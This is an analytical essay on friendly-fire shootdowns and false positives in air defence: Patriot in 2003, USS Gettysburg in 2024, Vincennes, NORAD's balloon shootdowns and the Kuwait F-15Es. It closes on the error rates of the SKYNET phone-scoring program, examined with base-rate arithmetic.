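According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on 2 April. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Under the safeguard, readying the launchers in that mode allowed them to fire, and the first available one did.

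Hawley believes the crew were firing at a missile that did not exist. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reported that he died instantly.

If Hawley is right, a perfect IFF system would not have saved White, because the track that the computer classified did not correspond to any aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gave a slightly different account in its unclassified summary: the aircraft itself was classified as a ballistic missile. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

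An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the particular shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the Air Force prevented false engagements largely by accepting that Patriot might not stop real missiles. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much damage the rule would have allowed.

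### What the Army knew before the war

The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that this was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown the same thing. It was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, Coyle suggested that this was because the Pentagon had never treated IFF as an important programme in the way it treated large, visible weapons.

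The Senate Armed Services Committee also complained in 2003 that the armed forces were slow to meet "longstanding" needs for identifying friendly forces, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). According to an Army briefing described in the same article, operators' skill at tracking other aircraft had deteriorated because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

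Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984, and early results suggested that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army initially told crews not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to direct each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no Patriot hit one, and he thinks the Army came out of the war with far too much confidence in the system.

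Hawley says that he wrote a paper in 1992 warning about over-reliance on automated air defence, and that it had no effect. More than a decade later, by his account, one of the Army's own investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley has reason to remember his warning as clear and ignored, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry both found independently of him that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

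The Army knew that IFF often failed and that the automatic mode could misclassify aircraft. These errors were therefore known false positives, even though nobody knew that this Tornado would not respond to IFF that night. The broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles are harder to classify. Someone had chosen them, but neither the British board nor the Defense Science Board says whether anyone had worked out how many friendly aircraft would match.

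### Whether Patriot's successes excuse its errors

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Adding the two shootdowns gives 11 engagements, 18% of them against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate "unacceptable". Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, so Patriot shot down one for roughly every 20,500 flights. The rate per flight is much lower than the rate per engagement because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile.

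The board pointed out that with about 60 batteries watching those flights, there may have been millions of chances for an error, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. To average only one shootdown in ten wars of this size, Patriot would need an error rate of about one in 410,000 flights. Demonstrating that rate in tests would take more than a million friendly flights without a mistake.

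The same arithmetic shows how little an unanswered IFF query should have counted for. Suppose that friendly aircraft fail to reply 5% of the time and that missiles never reply. Silence then multiplies the odds of a threat by 20, which moves them from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 200. If one friendly flight in 20 also happens to match the missile profile at some point, and every real missile does, a silent object with a matching profile still has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being a missile. Repeating the query adds nothing, because a transponder without power will stay silent. (The 5% figures are invented, but a system that performed "very poorly" could easily have done worse.)

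Using Patriot was almost certainly better than not using it. Commanders feared that the missiles might carry chemical warheads, and if nine of them had got through, they could have killed many more people than the three killed by Patriot's errors. This justifies using the system, but some of the errors were not a necessary result of defending against ballistic missiles.

Patriot shot down the Tornado because the aircraft met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board's figures include no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile, so the only known shot at a supposed one was a false positive. Tightening those criteria to fit Iraq's weapons would not have changed how Patriot handled ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to separate from Patriot's successes, because the shot came from the automatic mode that crews needed against fast missiles. Even in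 that case, a clearer command for preparing a launcher would have had very little downside.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Gettysburg is a cruiser equipped with Aegis, the combat system that links the radar, displays and missiles of many American warships. USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was also an Aegis cruiser. Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation of the shootdown in December 2025.

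On the night of 21–22 December 2024, aircraft from the carrier Truman attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. An official told The War Zone that the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and that the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The strike group had therefore faced a real attack shortly before the carrier's jets began returning.

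Gettysburg's crew mistook some of these jets for cruise missiles. Within about a minute the ship fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets. The two men in one of them saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. The other missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

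According to investigation findings quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several of the crew said that IFF had failed frequently and in different ways. The display sometimes showed old replies, omitted replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted mode that succeeded Mode 4), or failed to match replies to the right track. Link 16, the data network over which friendly aircraft and ships share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. That evening it was down for about three hours, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

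The people on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Sailors had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and a new team had taken over as the jets were returning. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

The investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Observers on Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. These beliefs were more dangerous together. Anyone who trusted IFF would conclude that a contact that didn't reply was probably not friendly, and anyone who thought all the friendly aircraft had landed would have no reason to suspect that IFF had failed.

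The location of the fault also mattered. In 2003 the broken IFF was in a single Tornado, and the other aircraft in the pair returned home. In 2024 the fault was on the ship, so it could affect every returning jet. A shipboard fault like this produces false alarms in clusters, which an average error rate per flight does not show.

The crew had few chances to find these problems in training. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Nobody from the cruiser took part in planning the attack on Yemen, and members of the watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

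The investigation put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire it called "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", yet the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. (Gettysburg's captain left the ship in early 2025. Marine Corps Times presents this as a removal, while The Washington Times (2025) says he had completed a standard tour.)

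The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor joint training, a failure to speak up on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, though it lists the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. The quoted findings are better evidence, and they describe the ship's IFF and Link 16 as deficient. They also support blaming people, because a crew that knew IFF was unreliable should have demanded more evidence before firing.

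Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group from the state of its equipment and its lack of practice. Different people could see individual faults, but nobody had assessed them together.

### What had changed since 2003

The British board's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations.

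The US Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers its most important change. It increased supervision of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors continued to appear in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

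The Gettysburg shootdown shows that some weaknesses investigators identified in 2003 existed elsewhere two decades later. It involved a different service and weapon, so it isn't evidence of whether the Army's changes worked.

| Weakness | Patriot in 2003 | Gettysburg in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode 4 often failed; the Tornado did not reply | Newer Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear on the display |
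| Shared air picture | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters | Link 16 was unreliable |
| Return routes | Planners had not allowed for the Patriot batteries | The watch team did not understand the return plan |
| Trust in the system | The Army had taught crews to trust it | The crew assumed that faulty equipment was working |

The return routes matter because they are one of the few checks that do not depend on a transponder. In 2005 the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, in addition to repairing IFF. A corridor protects aircraft only if missile crews know where it is and when to expect traffic in it.

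Leaving the decision to fire to a person was not enough protection either. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but on Gettysburg the captain himself made the decision. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Hawley had written that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and much the same applies when a captain has only a faulty display to rely on.

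After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found that the software fault affecting IFF was not confined to cruisers. It spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives. For comparison, it valued another Super Hornet of the same type, lost in May 2025, at $60 million. Friendly fire remained a wider problem after the repairs, and it brought down American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026.

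## Thresholds lowered after a missed threat: 1988, 2023 and 2026

The F-15Es over Kuwait went down about 21 hours after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers there without setting off an alarm. The two events may be connected, since a force that has just missed a threat has an obvious reason to act on less evidence next time, but two older cases fit that pattern better. The US Navy revised its rules for the Persian Gulf after missiles hit one of its frigates in 1987, and it shot down an airliner in 1988. In 2023 NORAD adjusted its radars after a Chinese balloon crossed North America, and within days fighters shot down three objects that were probably harmless balloons.

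A false positive that follows a lowered threshold isn't necessarily a result of it. Moving the hypothetical radar from its original threshold to the lower one raises false alarms from 10 a day to 80. Ten of the 80 would have happened anyway, so a given false alarm has a seven-in-eight chance of being due to the change. Nobody has counts like that for shootdowns, so an investigator has to ask whether the old rules or settings would have let the same object through. A real attack also usually means the area has become more dangerous, which would make crews quicker to fire even if nobody had changed a rule.

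### USS Stark and the revised rules of engagement

On the night of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran and said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship, which would make the attack itself a false positive.

Stark's crew had known of the aircraft for about an hour but failed to recognise that it was dangerous. An operator radioed the pilot twice without getting an answer. Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran and had left American warships alone, so an attack by one of them seemed very unlikely. The ship's radar did not show the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before it hit.

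The rules of engagement, which set out when commanders may open fire, already allowed Stark to defend itself. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's formal investigation in 1987, found that the crew could have warned the pilot and then fired without waiting to be hit. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons that night, and both left the service.

The United States revised the rules anyway. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said the new version clarified how commanders could respond to "hostile intent", meaning signs that an attack was coming. He said the revision made clear that they did not have to wait to be shot at and had a duty to protect their crews. In September 1987 the United States also warned airlines that aircraft near its warships should listen to the distress frequencies and be ready to identify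 themselves.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988*. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its sensor data on tape, so Fogarty could compare what the sensors measured with what the crew said they saw.

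| | Recorded by the ship | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode 2, which only military aircraft use, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height shortly before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

The airliner was on an ordinary route, well inside its air corridor though a few miles from the center, and climbed steadily until the missiles hit. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed.

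He traced the IFF error to a separate reader that an operator had pointed at the aircraft near the runway. The operator probably left the reader aimed there as the airliner flew on, and it may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Once someone had announced an F-14, others in the control room heard the label over their shared voice circuit and repeated it, which made it sound as if they had independently agreed. One officer warned the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be an airliner. Another sailor checked an airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

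The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part, because operators who expected an attack read the numbers to fit one. Kristan Dotterway, a naval officer, proposed a more mechanical explanation in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The airliner had received two track numbers, one from Vincennes and one from a nearby frigate. When the computers merged the tracks, they dropped the number from Vincennes and reassigned it to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked for data on the old number would have received accurate data on that aircraft instead of the airliner. If Dotterway is right, the system contributed more to the error than Fogarty concluded.

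Even without that fault, the display made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small panel and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. In his endorsement of the investigation, Crowe called for improvements to the display.

### Whether the crew acted reasonably

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was exchanging gunfire with boats and turning hard, and the aircraft was approaching without answering the radio. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crowe agreed, and thought it impossible to say how much the false report of a descent had influenced the decision. He also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle, though Vincennes had opened fire only four minutes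 before take-off and the airport's controllers may not have known about the fighting.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that Iranian forces had not acted threateningly in the preceding month, and that the cruiser's crew seemed eager to show what Aegis could do. He was only guessing at the crew's motives, but his reading of the aircraft is strong evidence that a crew in the same waters, under the same rules, could judge it correctly.

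Iranian F-14s were also mainly air-to-air fighters, with little known ability to attack ships. American intelligence had warned that Iran might have adapted some of them, so the crew could not rule out an attack, but identifying an aircraft as an F-14 was weaker evidence of danger than it seemed.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, found that the ships had sent most of their radio challenges on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Their calls on the civil distress frequency were mostly too vague for the pilots to know that they were being addressed. An innocent airliner would therefore probably have stayed silent too, so the silence should have counted for little as evidence of a threat.

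John Barry and Roger Charles went further in *Sea of Lies*, published in *Newsweek* in 1992, accusing the Navy of concealing that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. Crowe denied any cover-up but acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters. The ship's position is relevant to how the fight started, but it does not explain why the crew misread the altitude.

### Whether the revised rules caused the shootdown

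The old rules might well have allowed Rogers to fire the same missiles. Sharp had found that they would have let Stark fire at a jet that ignored warnings, and the aircraft Rogers believed he faced looked more threatening than that jet. The error came from a false picture of the aircraft, which no wording about hostile intent would have corrected.

However, the revision also gave captains more reason to fear waiting too long. The captain of the Stark had waited for better evidence and lost 37 sailors and then his career, and later captains were told not to repeat his mistake. The waters had also become more dangerous. An Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate in April 1988, and the two navies fought a battle four days later. All of this pushed crews toward firing sooner, so the response to Stark was probably one of several factors that made the shootdown more likely.

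Fogarty reports that in the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 125 of those challenges and airliners for only two, so crews had some reason to expect that an aircraft they challenged would be military. But only seven of the challenges were to F-14s, and none of the challenged aircraft attacked an American ship.

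The cost rule also gives a very different threshold if the aircraft might be an airliner. If a missed attack would kill 37 people, as on Stark, and the harmless alternative is a fighter with a crew of two, firing minimises expected deaths once an attack is more than 5% likely. If the alternative is an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold is 89%. It is still 42% if the attack would sink the cruiser and kill all of its roughly 400 sailors. (A captain may reasonably value his own crew more highly, and the deaths from a miss would also depend on whether other defences worked.) Rules that told captains not to wait were much easier to defend for encounters with military aircraft than for those beneath a civil air corridor. The crew's mistake was to think they were facing a military aircraft.

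### The Chinese balloon and NORAD's radar filters

NORAD's error in early 2023 was a plainer failure of detection. Task & Purpose's *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD’s warning system* (2023) reports that General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, admitted it had failed to detect four Chinese surveillance balloons before the large one that crossed North America that winter. Even for that balloon, the first alert came from the American command for the Indo-Pacific, on 27 January, according to *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025). An F-22 shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. Commanders had waited until it was over water because it was 200 feet tall and carried about 1,000 pounds of equipment.

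The radars had probably been discarding much of the evidence by design. Birds and rain mostly move slowly, so engineers set a velocity gate, the minimum speed at which the system shows an object to the operator. Many radars measure speed from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency as an object moves towards or away from the radar. A balloon drifting at 80 knots straight towards such a radar registers as 80 knots, but one drifting at the same speed at 60 degrees to the beam registers as only 40. With a gate at 50 knots, the operator would see only the first balloon. FlightGlobal reports that NORAD also filtered objects by size and altitude.

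After the Chinese balloon, analysts reviewed the data and adjusted the filters to show slower objects with weaker echoes. Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, told a Canadian parliamentary committee on 17 February that by lowering the filter, "we end up with the risk of having more false contacts" (testimony published by openparliament.ca). He mentioned birds and windblown dust, so NORAD was accepting more false positives of a known kind in order to see balloons.

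### Three objects in three days

American fighters shot down an object off Alaska on 10 February, another over Canada's Yukon on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February. Each time they used a heat-seeking missile, because the objects were too small for a reliable radar-guided shot.

VanHerck described the Lake Huron case that evening in the briefing transcribed as the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). NORAD had detected a contact over Canada the previous afternoon and sent F-15s to look for it over Montana. The pilots arrived shortly before dark and found nothing, the radar operators lost the track, and NORAD called the contact an anomaly. Overnight, an intermittent contact appeared farther east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object, but he had not confirmed this when other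 fighters shot it down the next day.

He had also judged that the object posed no military threat. NORAD's commander could order an attack on his own authority only if an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. This one had done neither, so the decision went to political leaders. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said at the briefing that the objects had flown near sensitive military sites and at heights where they might endanger airliners. Because nobody could identify them, President Joe Biden had acted "out of an abundance of caution".

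Four days later Biden said that the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Searchers recovered no debris from any of them, so this remains unconfirmed. All three detections were of real objects, so they were false positives only in the sense that the government treated harmless objects as dangerous enough to destroy.

The filter change probably made the detections possible. Pelletier said so, and Dalton thought it might "at least partly explain" the increase. VanHerck added that operators were also looking harder. NORAD had sent fighters after unexplained tracks for years, and these had sometimes turned out to be birds or weather. But as far as VanHerck could recall, it had never before shot at an object in American airspace. After the Chinese balloon, the government lowered its standards for both noticing and destroying objects, and the shootdowns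 required both changes.

Dalton explained the greater haste by saying that the smaller objects flew at the same altitudes as airliners, while the Chinese balloon had flown above them. The distinction is sensible, though the danger depended on the objects' weight, which nobody knew. Glesby and Lackenbauer describe fierce partisan criticism of the decision to let the Chinese balloon drift for days. That criticism probably affected the next decision, but no official has said so.

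The policy also had an odd effect, because the objects least able to carry anything dangerous were the most likely to remain unidentified. Pilots passing a tiny balloon at hundreds of miles an hour could not get a good look at it. Officials had identified the Chinese balloon as a spying device and let it fly across the country, but they later shot down smaller objects because they could not identify them.

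### How common harmless balloons were

Later figures suggest that the three unknown objects seen in three days were ordinary traffic, though they looked like a wave of intrusions at the time. Task & Purpose's *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups* reports that NORAD now detects about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, which averages about five every three days.

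A dozen a week is roughly 620 a year. If one Chinese surveillance balloon also crossed North America each year (a guess based on the handful that officials have mentioned), a newly detected balloon would have about a 1 in 620 chance of being Chinese. The chance would be even lower for an object far smaller than the one in January. Shooting down every such balloon with a $400,000 missile would cost about $250 million a year in missiles.

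NORAD did not have the weekly count in February 2023. Steven Armstrong, its vice director of operations, told Task & Purpose that the command had known about hobby balloons but "had no idea the extent and the numbers". But FlightGlobal notes that an American intelligence report from the previous month had reviewed unexplained sightings, many of them by military pilots, and classed 163 as balloons or similar objects. Anyone applying that experience to the new detections would have started by assuming they were probably balloons.

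### The missing hobby balloon

The object shot down over the Yukon may have belonged to the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, a club that flies "pico balloons", which carry a small radio tracker or camera and cost between $12 and $200. The club lost contact with one over Alaska or possibly Canada at about the time of the shootdown, and a wind forecast had put it over the Yukon that day. Steve Trimble of *Aviation Week* first reported the possible connection.

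This makes the match plausible, but pico balloons often stop transmitting for ordinary reasons, such as too little sunlight on their solar panels. The club said there was not enough evidence to tell what had happened. The object was probably a balloon, and quite possibly the club's, but there is no wreckage or final radio position near the intercept to confirm it.

### What NORAD changed afterwards

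NORAD avoided more shootdowns without returning to the old filters. Its staff searched online for hobbyists' tracking websites, asked people in the field which others to follow, and began comparing unknown tracks with the positions that balloons broadcast. In late April, they matched one track to a balloon on a public website, telephoned its owner and confirmed the launch without sending aircraft.

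This is close to independent confirmation, because the position comes from the balloon's own transmitter. A match is good evidence that an object is harmless, but a missing match proves little, since trackers fail and many balloons don't carry one. Treating every unmatched balloon as suspicious would repeat the mistake air-defence crews have made with silent IFF transponders.

The command also looks more closely at raw radar returns. Armstrong said that operators used to dismiss a poor-quality track if it appeared near bad weather or migrating birds. They now try harder to determine whether it is a real object. Because checking a website takes little effort, they can keep the first stage sensitive without passing every harmless balloon to a fighter pilot.

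### Port Shuaiba and the F-15Es, March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran answered with missiles and drones across the Gulf. The Army's investigation of the strike at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, became public in December. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report on the investigation, soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at 7 a.m. on 1 March. A loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38, and the soldiers took off their protective gear. Just before 10, a drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six of them.

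No radar or other sensor had detected the drone, and no alarm sounded. KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that soldiers heard a strange noise for about ten seconds before the explosion. A US official told the AP that the drone was a jet-powered version of Iran's Shahed (*US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, carried by The Times of Israel).

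The Army wrote that "every effort" had gone into preventing casualties and that its bases in Kuwait had layered defences. Soldiers who were at the port disagreed. One told the investigators that he knew of no air defence there, and the AP had earlier reported that the nearest protection was a Patriot battery poorly suited to drones. The soldiers' account of the port is more convincing, because the Army's statement about its bases across Kuwait doesn't show that any of their defences could detect a low-flying drone at Shuaiba. If none could, lowering the alarm threshold would not have helped.

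The three F-15Es went down at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March (7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait), according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged this.

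The rest of the story comes mainly from unnamed officials. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles. Sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected Kuwaiti aircraft and said a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not independently confirm the Journal's report but described it as consistent with the damage to one jet and the survival of all the crews.

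One of the Journal's sources linked the shootdown to the port, saying it came shortly after several drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace and one had hit the command post. According to this source, Kuwaiti officials were on edge when their radar detected approaching aircraft. "Shortly after" is misleading, because the official times put the two events nearly a full day apart. A more immediate reason for alarm may have been the hostile aerial targets that Kuwait's defence ministry said its forces had confronted around dawn on 2 March.

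No public evidence shows that Kuwait changed its rules of engagement, radar settings or standard for identifying aircraft after the Shuaiba attack. A more sensitive radar setting for small drones would not explain the loss of three large fighters, which any air-defence radar should have detected easily under the old setting. A lower standard for identifying aircraft could explain it, but so could an ordinary mistake in crowded airspace. American commanders said on 3 March that 200 fighters had taken part in the campaign, so there were many chances to mistake a friendly jet for an Iranian one.

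Basic facts about identification are also missing. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should query an unknown aircraft's IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, identify it by sight. He found the incident "perplexing" because an F-15E is hard to mistake for anything Iran flies. It is unclear whether the jets had their IFF switched on. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the possibility that they did reply and that the Kuwaiti crew or software was at fault. Nobody has said publicly whether the Kuwaiti pilot saw the aircraft before firing, or whether a ground controller had already told him they were hostile.

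In May, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the jets as lost to friendly fire, which establishes what happened to them but not why. Kuwait's military said only that it had taken "joint technical measures" after the shootdown. Unless investigators publish the IFF data and the pilot's orders, the attack on Shuaiba is a plausible reason for the pilot to have been nervous, but there is no evidence that it had any other effect.

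## Scoring people as suspected militants: SKYNET and Lavender

Investigators can usually establish whose aircraft a missile hit, but it is often much harder to establish whether a dead man was a militant, because the answer depends on secret intelligence and on who counts as a militant. Intelligence services have nevertheless used computers to score people by how closely they resemble known members of armed groups. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this on phone users in Pakistan with a program called SKYNET. Six Israeli officers say their army did the same in Gaza with a program called Lavender and used the results to choose whom to bomb. The NSA had measured SKYNET's errors, and the officers say the Israeli army had measured Lavender's.

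### How SKYNET ranked phones

Most of what the public knows about SKYNET comes from slides that Edward Snowden leaked and the news site The Intercept published in 2015. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) presents an experiment to find couriers, the people who carried messages by hand for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They believed that couriers used seven particular phones, and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways, even people who had never called a known courier.

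The records were metadata, which cover when and where people use their phones and whom they call, but not what they say. The analysts used each phone's metadata to calculate 80 measures, such as how many masts the phone had connected to and how many calls it received a day.

They first averaged these measures for the known couriers and scored every other phone by its distance from the average. This was hopeless, because catching half the couriers meant flagging at least 20% of ordinary phones, or 11 million across the country. They then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that works as follows:

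1. The program takes a random part of the data, with some of the phones and some of the 80 measures.
2. It builds a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that separates couriers from other people. One question might be whether a phone visited more than ten towns in a week.
3. It repeats this many times with different random parts.
4. It runs every phone through all the trees and combines their answers into one score.

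The analysts tested the program by training it on ordinary phones and six of the seven couriers' phones, then checking how highly the seventh scored against 100,000 phones chosen at random. They repeated this with each courier's phone left out in turn, and assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

The random forest flagged 0.18% of the ordinary phones when the threshold was set to miss half the couriers. The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and added these to the training data. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

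### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

Across 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18% produces 99,000 false positives, and a rate of 0.008% produces 4,400. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) gives 15,000 for the lower rate because it applies that rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones that the NSA scanned.

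The number of flagged phones that would belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there were, which no public source gives. The results below apply Bayes' rule to three guesses at the number of couriers, assuming each time that the system misses half of them.

| Couriers in Pakistan (assumed) | Flagged phones that are couriers' at 0.18% | Flagged phones that are couriers' at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
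| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 89 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2 |

If there were 1,000 couriers, the better version of the program would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other people, so about 90% of those flagged would be innocent.

The analysts also tried a much stricter cutoff, looking only at the 500 highest-scoring phones. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of them, whereas 500 random phones would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA may have started monitoring those phones for the same travel habits that gave them high scores. It also doesn't establish anything about the other 479.

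George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that the program would make far fewer mistakes in a group that already contained many suspects, such as the contacts of known suspects' contacts. In a group of 50,000 people that included 500 couriers, the program would flag half the couriers (250) and, at a false positive rate of 0.18%, only 89 other people. But the NSA measured that rate on random Pakistanis. People close to couriers probably live and travel more like them, so the real rate there would be higher. The slides also describe a scan of all 55 million phones, not a narrower group.

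### Patrick Ball's criticism of the test

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's results "ridiculously optimistic". He said the NSA's assessment of the program was "completely bullshit" if the agency had tested it on the records used to train it. The NSA did not test it that way for the couriers, since the analysts left each hidden phone out of the training data.

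The slides are less clear about whether the analysts trained and tested the program on the same 100,000 ordinary phones. If they did, the program could have partly memorised those phones as ordinary. It would then make more false alarms on phones it had never processed, and the 0.008% figure would be too low, perhaps by a lot.

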